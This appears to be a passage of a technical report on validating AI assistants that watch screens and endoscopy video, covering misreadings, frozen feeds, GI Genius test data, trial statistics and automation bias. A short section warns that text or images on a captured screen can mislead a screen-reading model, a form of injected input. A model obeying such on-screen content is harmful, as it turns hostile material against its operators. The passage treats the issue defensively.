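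The 93% and 25.7% figures come from different pictures with different scoring, so they can't be used to rank the models. They do show that a reading accuracy quoted without its test pictures is nearly useless to a buyer. The rise from 86% to 93% is encouraging because it came from looking more closely and calculating, which almost any assistant could do.

An assistant may also misread what is displayed as what would usually appear there. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models overall, solved 58.0% of the text-reading questions and 65.4% of the colour questions within three tries. The researchers had removed questions that models answered easily, so these results don't show everyday error rates. In one question, a speech bubble contained the letters "cirto",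 but four models from four companies all answered "Grito" on every try. "Grito" is Spanish for "shout", the word one would expect in such a bubble.

If the same tendency carries over to control screens, it would do the most harm to abnormal readings, which operators need most. The example also weakens the case for using a second model as a cross-check. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, on tasks where five or more models failed, a median of 80% of those models failed for exactly the same reason. A simple digit reader with fixed rules would probably check a large model better than another large model would.

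A polyp detector can mistake other things for polyps. Lux and colleagues reviewed the false markers that the detector EndoMind drew in 41 colonoscopies. The usual causes were stool, air bubbles and bits of bowel lining that suction had pulled into a bump. The median false-positive rate was 2.2% per examination. The researchers doubted that they could eliminate every false marker without missing real polyps, which are often covered in mucus when they first come into view.

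### Skipped and late frames

Many assistants do not analyse every frame. EndoMind's network analyses only every second or third frame and applies each result to the frames in between. At 50 frames a second, analysed frames are at most 60 milliseconds apart, and polyps stay in view longer than that. In the same 41 examinations, the median time from a polyp's first appearance to its first marker was 130 milliseconds.

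The assistant is more likely to miss an event when the event is short and the interval between screenshots is long. If an alarm lights up for half a second and the assistant takes a screenshot every five seconds, it misses the alarm nine times out of ten. A blinking lamp can also look steadily on or steadily off if the assistant takes every screenshot at the same point in the lamp's cycle.

A model can also fall behind when it does receive the frames. In *Lost in Motion*, Fu, Santos-Martín and colleagues (2026) used a testing machine to move the pointers of three instruments at set speeds and gave four models the videos at five frames a second. A model passed if its readings had an average error of at most 5% of the range and closely followed the true movement. Only GPT-5.4 Thinking passed any tests, and only with some movements of one linear gauge. Some models reported a constant value while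 the needle moved, and others held one value for several frames and then jumped to another.

These were the leading models of early 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. Hansen and Xu report that the later Google robotics model can identify when something happens in a video, such as the right time to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That may be good enough for a tank that fills over several minutes, but an error of about a second is large for a moving endoscope.

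### Frozen feeds

The constant readings that Fu and colleagues found are especially worrying because they look like a stable process. A frozen feed looks the same. A feed can freeze at several points between the sensor and the assistant's advice, and each point needs its own check.

| What has stopped | What the operator sees | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The data behind the display | Old numbers beside a running clock | A value that normally flickers stays constant, or a time stamp on the data stops advancing |
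| The display program | A screen on which nothing moves | The clock on the screen falls behind the assistant's own clock |
| The capture path to the assistant | A live screen, with advice about an old picture | The clock comparison again, or camera frames that match pixel for pixel |
| The assistant's own reading | A live screen, with advice about an old value | The pixels around a number change but the reading does not |

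The cases in the lower two rows are more dangerous for the operator, who sees a live picture and has no reason to suspect that the advice is out of date. This can happen even with pass-through, if the copy of the video fed to the network freezes while the main picture continues.

Checking for identical frames is a good way to detect a frozen picture in endoscopy, because random noise in a live camera picture means two successive frames practically never match. The software has to allow for doctors who freeze the picture on purpose to take a still. On a screen of numbers, identical frames are normal, so the software has to check the clock instead. All four models in *Lost in Motion* read the digital clock in the videos almost perfectly, even though they failed on the gauges beside it. A clock that shows seconds also reveals a constant delay, which is harder to notice than a freeze because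 the picture keeps moving.

The clock doesn't help if the data has stopped but the display program is still running. The assistant has to judge whether a value has stayed the same for too long. Suppose the last digit of a live reading has a one-in-five chance of changing each second. An assistant that raises an alarm after 30 seconds without a change would raise about 21 false alarms a day. Waiting 60 seconds cuts that to about one every five weeks, but a real freeze then goes unreported for a minute. If the display shows a time stamp for the data itself, the assistant can avoid this trade-off by reading it.

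Whichever check it uses, the assistant should withdraw its advice and display a clear fault message when the picture is too old.

Displays do freeze in practice. *Failed Displays*, Flying's digest of reports that maintenance shops sent to the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists freezing among cockpit display faults. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, studied how plant staff detect and manage degraded displays and instruments, and added the resulting guidance to its document on control-room interfaces.

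The evidence on AI assistants is more limited. The monitor and gauge studies mostly used still photographs, in which a frozen screen looks like any other. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted endoscopic diagnosis of esophageal squamous cell carcinoma*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on AI that looks for oesophageal cancer and found that studies report delays and failure modes inconsistently. A high accuracy figure from such a study therefore gives little assurance about a frozen feed. The maker has to test for frozen feeds separately, by pausing each link in the chain while the rest keeps running.

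### The screen as untrusted input

An assistant that captures a whole screen also takes in material that the watched system's maker did not write, such as emails, web pages or comments typed into a form. Text or images on a screen can mislead a model that reads it, as *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) found for programs that operate a computer from screenshots. Developers should therefore treat the screen as untrusted input, as web developers do with anything a visitor types.

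Assistants vary greatly in how exposed they are to outside influence. A polyp detector receives images of the inside of a bowel and can only draw markers, so outsiders have few opportunities to influence it and little to gain. A vision-language model that reads an office desktop and writes free text is much more exposed. Its developer can reduce the risk by restricting its advice to a fixed set of messages and by capturing only the part of the screen that the task needs. For example, an assistant that reads six number fields on a patient monitor does not need the notes window beside them.

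## Testing the advice, and testing it again when the watched system changes

The usual way to measure how often an assistant gives wrong advice is a *standalone test*, which compares its output with known answers without involving the operator. The FDA's 2021 review of GI Genius describes such a test in detail. Cosmo ran it on recorded colonoscopies and has since used the same recordings to test later versions of GI Genius.

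### The videos and the reference answers

The recordings came from a clinical trial of methylene blue, a dye that some patients took as tablets before their colonoscopy. Cosmo trained the network on videos from 568 patients and held back videos from another 150 for the test. According to the review, which Innolitics reproduces, 105 of the held-out videos contained a total of 338 polyps that doctors had removed and a laboratory had confirmed. The other 45 contained none. Together the 150 videos had 5,805,587 frames, or about 38,700 per patient.

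To create the reference answers, endoscopists went through the clips around each removed polyp and drew a box round it in every frame where they could see it. A green square from GI Genius counted as correct if it overlapped their box closely enough.

A marker helps little once the doctor has seen the polyp, so Cosmo also measured how soon doctors notice each one. Five experts watched the 338 clips, mixed with 49 one-minute clips without polyps. They stopped the video as soon as they saw a polyp and pointed to it. Cosmo measured each expert's reaction time on separate clips and corrected for it. On average, GI Genius marked a polyp 1.27 seconds before the average expert spotted it. For 11 polyps, none of the experts gave a usable answer.

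The reference answers cover only polyps that a doctor found and removed in the original trial, which is a serious gap. *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems* (Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues, 2023) cites research in which doctors missed 17% to 48% of adenomas. Any overlooked polyps in the held-out videos have no box, so a correct marker on one of them counted as a false alarm. The test therefore measures how well GI Genius finds polyps that doctors find anyway, although GI Genius is meant to help with the ones they miss. For their own test, Troya and colleagues had an experienced gastroenterologist review whole colonoscopies frame by frame, and their reference answers include at least one polyp that the examining doctor had missed.

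The test can show whether the network merely memorised its training videos, but it is much weaker evidence of how the network would do in other hospitals, because the held-out patients took part in the same trial as the training patients.

### How long a marker lasts

GI Genius often puts a square marker on something for only a fraction of a second. The review therefore breaks the results down by how long a marker stayed on the same object. A polyp counts as marked in time if the marker appeared by the time the average expert saw the polyp.

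| Markers counted | Polyps marked in time | False objects per patient |
|---|---|---|
| All | 82% | 156 |
| Longer than 0.1 seconds | 70% | 65 |
| Longer than 0.2 seconds | 59% | 33 |
| Longer than 0.5 seconds | 35% | 10 |
| Longer than 1 second | 21% | 4 |
| Longer than 2 seconds | 10% | 1.3 |

The percentages match counts out of 327 (82% is 268 polyps), so the calculation seems to leave out the 11 polyps without a usable expert answer, which may well have been the hardest to see.

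The first row includes polyps that GI Genius marked for a single frame, which is too short for anyone to act on. A doctor who notices only markers that last more than half a second would get early help with 35% of the polyps and see 10 false objects per examination. The row closest to real use depends on what doctors notice, which a standalone test cannot measure.

GI Genius also marks far more false objects than polyps. The test videos contain 2.3 polyps per patient, so even if it marked every one, only about one marked object in 70 would be a polyp.

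Hiding a marker until it has lasted for several frames would reduce false markers, but it would also delay every correct one. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026), a review, summarises a frame-by-frame study of the GI Genius software from March 2020. The software produced about 101 false markers per colonoscopy, most of them only one or two frames long. A six-frame minimum would have removed 86% of them, but the software began to miss some polyps, especially flat ones, when the minimum was more than three frames.

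Olympus lets the user choose between two settings of its detector, Endo-AID. Troya and colleagues tested both on 101 recorded colonoscopies. Type A marked 65.6% of the frames that showed a polyp and put false markers on 2.52% of all frames. Type B reduced the false markers to 0.63% of frames, but it marked only 53.0% of the polyp frames and missed one polyp altogether. A hospital that relies on a published result for such a product needs to know which setting produced it.

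### Why frame and polyp results differ so much

In the 2021 test, GI Genius found 337 of the 338 polyps (99.7%), but it marked only about half of the frames in which a polyp was visible. A polyp counted as found if the marker landed on it in at least one frame.

One frame is a very low bar, since the 338 polyps account for 461,790 frames, an average of nearly 1,400 each. In many of those frames the polyp was probably blurred, partly behind a fold or covered in fluid. A person going through the video can still draw a box around it because they saw it clearly a moment earlier, but the network may fail to recognise it.

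A developer has to count missed polyps, because the rate of missed polyps can't be calculated from the rate of missed frames. A flat, pale polyp is hard to recognise in nearly all of its frames, so the network's chances of finding it in each frame are not independent. If they were independent and each was 50%, ten frames would be enough to find 99.9% of polyps.

The frame results also depend on the statistical method. For large polyps, one of Cosmo's two analyses gave 33% of frames and the other 50%. The FDA's reviewers had too little information to decide which method was more appropriate. They were not very worried about a low result for large polyps, since doctors are less likely to miss those.

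These different measures make it hard to compare products. Innolitics reports that the rival SKOUT detected 97.87% of polyps in its standalone test, which looks much better than 82% for GI Genius and slightly worse than 99.7%. Detectors can be ranked only by running them on the same material. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer-aided detection (CADe) software* did this with several products. Two versions of Medtronic's software reached 97.9% and 98.3%, and the full range across products was 84.9% to 98.7%.

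### Later versions on the same videos

Cosmo updated the detector in July 2021 and again in January 2024. Innolitics gives the figures for version 2, and the May 2026 FDA filing gives the same figures for version 4.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps marked in time | 82.0% | 86.5% | 88.1% |
| Polyp frames marked | 49.6% | 58.3% | 60.1% |
| Other frames wrongly marked | 2.02% | 1.96% | 1.79% |
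| False objects per patient, under half a second | about 146 | about 106 | 97 |
| False objects per patient, over half a second | about 10 | about 11 | 10 |

Version 4 marked about 20 more polyps in time than version 1. It also showed about a third fewer brief false markers. The number of longer false markers, which a doctor is more likely to notice and check, hardly changed.

Using the same videos each time makes the versions easy to compare, since any difference must come from the software. But a developer who keeps seeing results from one test set may gradually tune the software to it, even unintentionally, so results on new videos are better evidence. Nothing in the filings suggests that Cosmo tuned its software this way.

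Troya and colleagues compared the March 2020 and October 2021 versions of the GI Genius software on their own videos. The share of polyp frames marked rose from 50.6% to 67.9%, a larger gain than Cosmo had measured. False markers also rose, from 2.75% to 3.80% of frames, whereas Cosmo had found a slight fall. The newer version missed a flat growth that the older one had caught, although the growth was in view for more than ten seconds. If the doctor had missed it too, the patient's next examination would have come seven years late under German and US guidelines.

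A new version of a polyp detector can be better on average and still miss polyps that the old version found. A developer can look for these misses, which the average hides, by listing every polyp that only the old version found.

Tests on recorded video can also underestimate the false-alarm rate. *Gaze responses to false-positive computer-aided detection prompts during colonoscopy* (2026) reports that a detector called EndoAdd produced 0.84 false alarms a minute on 33 minutes of recorded video and 2.77 a minute in 42 live examinations. The comparison is rough because the recordings and live examinations involved different patients. Developers should still measure the false-alarm rate on complete examinations, including the parts where the doctor is washing the bowel or removing a polyp.

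### How many trials a claim needs

A test without failures does not prove that failures never happen. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with such a result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

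The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million trials, a tester therefore needs about three million trials without a failure. One failure raises the number to about 4.7 million.

Version 4 of GI Genius marked all 338 polyps in at least one frame. By the formula, its true miss rate could still be as high as 0.9%. This estimate is optimistic because polyps in the same patient share a bowel, camera and lighting. If each of the 105 patients counts as one trial, the test shows only that GI Genius would completely miss a polyp in fewer than about 3% of such patients.

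The 5.8 million frames may seem to offer far stronger evidence, but they come from only 150 people. Two successive frames are nearly identical, and if the network handles one correctly it will almost certainly handle the next one correctly too. Statisticians describe this with the within-patient correlation ρ, which is 0 if frames from the same patient are no more alike than frames from different patients and 1 if they all give the same result. With N frames in total and m frames per patient, the number of independent frames that would give the same precision is

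N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Even with ρ as small as 0.01, the divisor is 1 + 38,703 × 0.01, or about 388, so the 5.8 million frames count as only about 15,000 independent ones. If the network made no mistakes in any of the 5.8 million, the formula would give an upper limit on its error rate of one frame in 5,000, far above one in a million.

Longer videos would hardly help, because when m, the number of frames per patient, is large, N_eff is close to the number of patients divided by ρ, here 150/0.01 = 15,000. Getting the equivalent of three million independent frames at the same correlation would require 30,000 patients.

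The review does not report the correlation ρ, but it can be estimated from the confidence intervals. False markers appeared in 2.02% of frames, with a 95% interval from 1.72% to 2.35%. About 7,700 independent frames would give an interval that wide, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.02. For frames with a polyp, the interval runs from 45% to 54%. By the same calculation, those 461,790 frames provide only about as much information as 500 independent ones. A correlation of 0.01 is, if anything, too low.

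Safety standards in other industries require far more than this. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) puts the lowest level for aviation software at one failure in a thousand hours. Software that processes ten images a second would need to be right 99.999997% of the time to reach that level, if every image it got wrong counted as a failure.

A polyp detector doesn't have to meet such a target, because one wrong frame does no harm and the doctor is searching too. Lohn points out that a system can be more reliable than its parts if a person has a chance to intervene.

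Hospital use could in principle supply the missing numbers. Troya, Kafetzis and colleagues (2026), in *Gastrointestinal endoscopic image style transfer using EndoStyle*, put the number of gastrointestinal endoscopies in the United States at more than 17.7 million a year. A few million logged procedures would support a claim of about one fault per million procedures, provided the fault leaves a trace in the log, as a crash does. Missed polyps would not show up in the log, because nobody draws reference boxes in routine use. The count also has to start again whenever an update changes the part of the software the claim covers.

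### Results for each processor

The 2021 review gives separate results for four models of video processor. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals from the first of Cosmo's two statistical methods.

| Processor | Polyps | Videos with polyps | Polyp frames marked | Other frames wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympus CV-180 | 138 | 44 | 54% (46–62%) | 1.80% |
| Olympus CV-190 | 93 | 28 | 43% (34–52%) | 1.26% |
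| Fujifilm VP-4450HD | 52 | 16 | 46% (34–58%) | 0.85% |
| Pentax EPK-i7000 | 12 | 5 | 25% (11–49%) | 1.45% |

The Pentax result comes from only five patients, so it may be less alarming than it looks. Cosmo's second method gives 40% for the same videos. GI Genius found all 12 Pentax polyps in at least one frame, but 12 out of 12 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 22%, or higher if polyps in the same patient tend to be alike. Only seven of the 150 videos came from this processor. The FDA's reviewers advised caution with the small groups and listed them among the submission's uncertainties, but the device still went on sale as compatible with the Pentax model.

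The larger groups are also hard to interpret. The rate of false markers was twice as high with the CV-180 as with the Fujifilm processor. This may be due to the processors, or to differences in the patients, doctors and bowel preparation. Separating these causes would require pictures of the same bowel from different processors.

### When the picture changes

The watched system's manufacturer can change the display at any time without telling the assistant's maker. A new processor may have a higher resolution, and a software update may shift the colours or move the patient's name to another corner of the screen. *Advancing artificial intelligence applicability in endoscopy* notes that the camera image already varies in shape and position between recordings, and that this variation and the text around the image reduce AI performance.

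The hospital can also change the picture. Olympus's CV-190 processor offers 16 enhancement settings for sharpness and contrast, and the differences between them are often hard to see. *Impact of standard enhancement settings of endoscopy systems* (Jong, Kusters and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hospital's technical staff usually choose the setting in advance, and that many endoscopists may not know which one they are using.

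Jong and colleagues isolated the effect of these settings. They used software that converts a CV-190 image from one setting to another to show an AI system the same tissue in 16 versions. They first tested a detector for early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet. Depending on the setting, it recognised between 83% and 92% of the images with abnormal tissue. A second system sorted polyps into those that can turn into cancer and those that are harmless. It correctly recognised between 45% and 63% of the harmless ones.

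The variation was largest when the training images all came from one extreme setting. A Barrett's detector trained only on the strongest sharpening recognised between 66% and 89%. Retraining on images converted to all 16 settings narrowed that range to between 89% and 91%. The polyp classifier improved too, but its results for harmless polyps still ranged from 55% to 63%. Retraining this way needs no new patients, but it does need conversion software, and Jong and colleagues used a proprietary tool. Whether a maker can get such a tool may depend on whether the processor's manufacturer is willing to help.

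Better training also improved a Barrett's detector. *Evaluation of an improved computer-aided detection system for Barrett's neoplasia* tested the old and new versions across the same 16 settings. The median share of healthy images that the detector correctly left unmarked rose from 74% to 85%.

A new processor does not always make a detector worse. Troya, Kafetzis and colleagues trained one polyp detector on public images from several processors and another only on Fujifilm images. On videos from an Olympus CV-190, the multi-processor detector marked 49% of the polyp frames and the Fujifilm-only detector marked 35%, though the Fujifilm-only detector also had fewer training images. On videos from the newer Olympus CV-1500, which neither was trained on, the multi-processor detector marked 51%. Training on several processors may have helped it work with a new one. A maker can't tell in advance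 which changes will matter, so it has to test them.

### How Cosmo retested GI Genius for new processors

In May 2023 Cosmo added the Olympus CV-1500 to the processors that GI Genius can use. The CV-1500 can send a 4K picture, which has four times as many pixels as the high-definition picture the detector was built for. According to filing K231143, reproduced by Innolitics, Cosmo avoided changing the detector by using a small program called a wrapper. The wrapper shrinks each 4K frame to high definition before the detector receives it, then enlarges the detector's markers to fit the 4K picture. The doctor still sees the original frames.

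Cosmo tested this arrangement on 42 recorded procedures, using a non-inferiority test to check whether the new result was worse than the old one by more than an agreed margin. The CV-1500 can send either a 4K or a high-definition signal, and Cosmo tested only the 4K signal because it considered this the worst case for compatibility. The argument is reasonable, since the 4K signal goes through an extra conversion. But Cosmo also relied on it to approve the older hardware for the high-definition signal without a separate test. If the CV-1500's colours differ between its two outputs, testing the 4K output would not reveal a problem with the high-definition one.

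In July 2024 Cosmo added two Pentax processors, the EPK-i5500c and the EPK-i8020c. The filing, K241887 (FDA, 2024), describes a similar non-inferiority test on 40 recorded procedures from each processor, a clear improvement on the five to seven Pentax videos used for the first authorisation.

When Cosmo moved the detector to new hardware in the same filing, the frame counts for the original 150 videos stayed the same. Neither of the new Pentax processors produced those videos, so the counts don't measure how the detector performs on the new processors' output. Cosmo needed the 40 new recordings from each processor to test that.

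Neither public summary gives the margin or the results, so an outsider cannot tell how large a drop Cosmo would have accepted. The 2021 test, which used 105 videos with polyps, measured the share of marked frames to within about 4 or 5 percentage points either way. With 40 procedures, the uncertainty would be about 7 points, and more if some of the videos contained no polyps, so a test of this size could miss a moderate loss of sensitivity.

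Converted video could make such tests more sensitive. If a maker could turn the original 150 videos into what the new processor would have shown, it could compare the two versions of each polyp, as in the study by Jong and colleagues. Troya, Kafetzis and colleagues built a program, EndoStyle, that imitates five processors. Endoscopists accepted 86% of its converted images as coming from the same examination as a video clip, compared with 89% of real images. But its developers point out that an image that convinces a doctor may still differ from a real one in ways that matter to a neural network. A maker could therefore use converted video to look for problems, but would still need some recordings from the real processor.

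### Locked versions, compatibility lists and start-up checks

These tests are useful only if the hospital uses the same detector that Cosmo tested. Makers usually ensure this by *locking* the version, so that the network stops learning once it is on sale. The unchanged frame counts suggest that GI Genius is locked. Locking prevents changes in the assistant from invalidating the test results, but it also prevents the assistant from adapting when the watched system changes.

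A compatibility list, which limits GI Genius to processors that Cosmo has tested, deals with part of that problem. But the filings identify processors only by model name. A CV-190 at its weakest sharpening and a CV-190 at its strongest are therefore the same entry, although Jong and colleagues found that such differences can change an AI system's results considerably. A more useful list would also give the enhancement settings and the version of the processor's software.

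Some changes show up when the device starts. GI Genius's check of its program files detects damage to the detector but not to the incoming picture. If an update has moved or resized the endoscopic image, the four corner markers no longer frame it, and staff can correct the field of view in a menu. Neither the file check nor the markers would reveal a shift in colour or sharpness.

A hospital could test for such a shift fairly cheaply by pointing an endoscope at a printed colour chart after every service visit and comparing the picture with a stored one. Playing an old recording into the assistant would not be enough, because the recording bypasses the processor, where the change may have happened.

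### Monitors that switch the advice off

Start-up checks also miss changes during a procedure. Endoscopists often switch from white light to narrow-band imaging, which uses selected colours of light to make blood vessels easier to see. In the recordings of Troya and colleagues, 56,902 of about 2.16 million frames used narrow-band imaging. GI Genius is for white light only, so those frames are outside its operating domain.

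An *operating-domain monitor* is a program that compares the current input with the conditions under which the maker validated the assistant, and switches off the advice if the two differ too much. The 2021 review lists seven software modules in GI Genius, and none of the descriptions mentions such a comparison.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, show how to build one from recorded data. They work at the German Aerospace Center and tested their method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each recorded situation, described by a few numbers such as speeds and distances, becomes an anchor point. The monitor gives a new situation x a score αᵢ(x) for each anchor i, which is 1 at the anchor itself and falls towards 0 with distance. It then combines the scores:

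α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If a new situation scores 0.6 for one anchor, 0.5 for another and 0 for the rest, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The monitor accepts the situation if the total exceeds a threshold, which developers set using a second batch of valid recordings. For example, they might choose a threshold at which the monitor wrongly rejects at most 10% of valid situations.

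The method is much better than drawing a boundary around all the data. In one experiment, Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the middle of the data and treated it as forbidden. The smallest convex shape enclosing the remaining data wrongly accepted 55% of test points from the forbidden region. Their monitor accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% after they gave it examples of forbidden situations.

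The monitor also rejects many valid situations. With the threshold set for 10% wrong rejections, it accepted only 59% of the valid test situations for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the recordings didn't cover large parts of the permitted range. The 10% rate holds only for situations that resemble the recordings.

To use this method on colonoscopy video, a developer would first have to reduce each frame to a few numbers, such as average colour, sharpness and the position of the image border. The monitor would also have to assess several seconds of video at a time. If it acted on single frames and wrongly rejected 1% of them, it would switch the advice off about every two seconds at 50 frames a second.

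A monitor of this kind measures how familiar the input is, and familiar input can still be dangerous. Christensen and colleagues warn that unsafe conditions remain inside the domain if they are common in the recordings. If the monitor were a second neural network, somebody would have to validate that network and define its operating domain too.

Setting the threshold is partly a matter of judgement. Lohn found that the accuracy of neural networks declines gradually as the input becomes less familiar, so there is no clear cutoff for a monitor to detect. Christensen and colleagues suggest using their continuous score for graded warnings. For a polyp detector, a slight drift in colour might trigger a message to the technical staff, while a switch to narrow-band imaging would turn the markers off at once.

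Lohn argues that recognising unfamiliar input is most valuable when a person can take over. An endoscopist can take over as long as the monitor clearly shows that it has switched the advice off.

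## How advice changes decisions without being noticed

Testing the assistant alone leaves out the operator, who may follow the advice, ignore it or start working differently because it is available. People rarely notice these changes in themselves. To find them, researchers have to compare decisions made with and without the advice.

### Four routes of influence

One way advice changes decisions is by redirecting visual attention. A green square on an endoscopy image attracts the endoscopist's attention, and while the endoscopist examines it, nobody is searching the rest of the bowel wall.

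The tool can also influence the doctor when it marks nothing. After hundreds of examinations in which it marked nearly every polyp, a doctor may start to take an unmarked screen as a sign that there are no polyps and move on sooner.

A first suggestion can also *anchor* judgement, meaning that people start from it and adjust too little. GI Genius often makes the first suggestion by marking a polyp before the doctor spots it. Its square shows only where to look and leaves the doctor plenty to decide, whereas an assistant that names a diagnosis provides a much stronger anchor.

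Finally, people who no longer have to search alone may get worse at it. This *deskilling* would affect decisions even when the assistant is off.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice, or the absence of it, over other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. In an *error of commission*, the operator acts on wrong advice, for example by removing harmless tissue because the assistant drew a square around it. In an *error of omission*, the operator fails to act because the assistant gave no prompt, for example by missing an unmarked polyp they would have noticed on their own.

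Operators can also trust an assistant too little. *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes endoscopists who dismiss valid alerts, which wastes good advice.

### A measure of influence

The *influence* of advice on a decision is the difference in how often people make that decision with the advice shown and with it hidden, on matched cases:

influence = P(decision | advice shown) − P(decision | advice hidden)

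P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Matched cases are either the same cases judged twice or two groups that random assignment has made similar.

Suppose doctors look at 1,000 spots in recorded colonoscopies, 200 of them polyps and 800 harmless. They decide which spots they would remove, first without the advice and then, some weeks later, with it.

| | Removed, advice hidden | Added with advice | Dropped with advice | Removed, advice shown |
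|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 polyps | 140 | 24 | 4 | 160 |
| 800 harmless spots | 40 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| All 1,000 spots | 180 | 54 | 14 | 220 |

The doctors remove 18% of the spots without the advice and 22% with it, so the influence is 4 percentage points. That small figure does not show that the advice changed 68 decisions. Half of the changes are good, with the doctors removing 24 polyps they would have left and leaving 10 harmless spots they would have removed. The other 34 are harmful. The doctors make 30 errors of commission by removing harmless spots they would have left. They also leave 4 polyps they would have removed, and these decisions are errors of omission if the assistant had not marked the polyps.

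The doctors decide correctly on 900 spots both times, so comparing accuracy alone would show no effect. Whether the advice is worth having depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A polyp left behind may turn into cancer, whereas an unnecessary removal takes time and carries a small risk of bleeding.

A real experiment also has to account for doctors changing their minds without advice. If they would have changed 30 decisions on a second look anyway, many of the 68 changes were not due to the advice. To measure this, some of the doctors should judge the spots twice with the advice hidden both times.

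With live patients, a doctor can't repeat the examination as if for the first time. Researchers therefore assign some patients to colonoscopy with the tool and others to colonoscopy without it. Comparing the groups shows the tool's net influence, but it doesn't separate good changes from harmful ones, because nobody knows what the doctor would have done if the same patient had been in the other group.

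### Why acceptance rates and questionnaires miss it

A maker can easily log how often operators follow the advice, but this acceptance rate is a poor measure of influence. Suppose two doctors each remove 90 of 100 marked spots. Without the markers, the first would have removed the same 90 and the second only 50. Both have an acceptance rate of 90%, but the markers had no effect on the first doctor's decisions and raised the second's removal rate by 40 percentage points. The rate also leaves out the influence of the assistant's silence, because a doctor who passes an unmarked polyp has no advice to accept or reject.

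Operators can't fill this gap by describing their own experience. A doctor who misses a polyp doesn't know they missed it, so they can't report that the tool contributed.

The makers of GI Genius nevertheless relied partly on such reports. The FDA's 2021 review, which Innolitics reproduces, describes a 19-question survey of the endoscopists, nurses and other staff in the device's clinical trial. Its topics included how visible the markers were, how accurate they seemed and whether the device malfunctioned. Staff answered 13 of the questions on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average scores ranged from 3.87 to 4.73, above the target of 3.

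The survey is reasonable evidence that staff could operate the device, but weak evidence about over-reliance. Yet the FDA's table of health risks lists only the usability assessment and the labelling as safeguards against over-reliance. The clinical trial is more informative because it compared what doctors found with and without the tool.

### What doctors find with the tool switched on

In that trial, six endoscopists at three Italian hospitals examined 700 patients, half of them randomly assigned to be examined with GI Genius. The FDA's main analysis covers the 263 patients at low risk of cancer. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 55.1% of the patients examined with the tool and 42.0% of those examined without it, after adjustment for age, sex and reason for the examination.

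The effect on this outcome among low-risk patients is therefore 13.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.09 to 23.3, so the true gain could be almost nothing or very large. The results for the whole trial of 685 patients are more certain. Sánchez gives the published figures as 54.8% against 40.4%.

The trial also tested for errors of commission. Of the growths that doctors removed, 62.1% were clinically significant with the tool and 65.2% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial could not detect errors of omission in the same way, because if the tool led doctors to miss a few polyps and find many others, the overall detection rate would still rise, as in the example with 1,000 spots.

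Later trials found a smaller average gain. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials with more than 36,000 patients. Doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used a detector and 36.7% when they did not. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) reports that 40 of the 44 trials favoured the detectors. For GI Genius alone, the adenoma detection rate rose from 50% to 55%.

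Some of these were tandem trials, in which each patient has two colonoscopies in a row and the second shows what the first missed. The share of adenomas missed fell from 35.3% to 16.1% with a detector. This is strong evidence that detectors help doctors find polyps that are in plain view.

It is less clear how much patients gain. Most of the additional growths found are tiny and seldom become cancer. The number of advanced adenomas found, which are more dangerous, was nearly the same with a detector (0.16 per colonoscopy) as without one (0.15). However, in the 22 trials that reported it, the share of patients with advanced growths rose from 11.5% to 12.7%. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation for or against detectors in 2025 because the evidence on cancer and deaths was too uncertain.

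Detectors also lead doctors to remove more harmless tissue. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, cite a pooled analysis of 28 trials in which doctors using AI removed 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are mostly harmless. The adenoma detection rate rose by 20% in relative terms. The tool influenced both results, and an evaluation that reports only the adenoma detection rate makes it look better than it is.

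### Weaker results in everyday practice

An endoscopy unit at Stanford tried GI Genius for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of patients with it and 41.8% without it, and the unit stopped using it. Other studies in routine practice, including a pooled analysis of non-randomised studies, have also found little or no benefit. But a Danish trial with 795 patients, which Zhang and colleagues describe, found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with GI Genius and 46.6% without it.

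One explanation is that doctors behave differently in a trial. They can see whether the detector is on, and they know that somebody is counting what they find. Spadaccini and colleagues describe a study that avoided much of this problem by hiding the markers from the endoscopist, while a second observer with access to the detector followed the examination in real time. The additional finds raised the adenoma detection rate by only 1.1% and changed the date of the next examination in 2.3% of cases.

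The doctors never saw the markers, so the detector could not change how they searched. The 1.1% is therefore roughly what a detector adds to an ordinary search. The gain in the pooled trials was about 8 percentage points, and part of that larger gain may come from doctors searching harder when the detector is on, or less hard when it is off. The comparison is only suggestive, because the patients and doctors differed and the second observer may have dismissed some correct markers.

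### What doctors find after the tool is switched off

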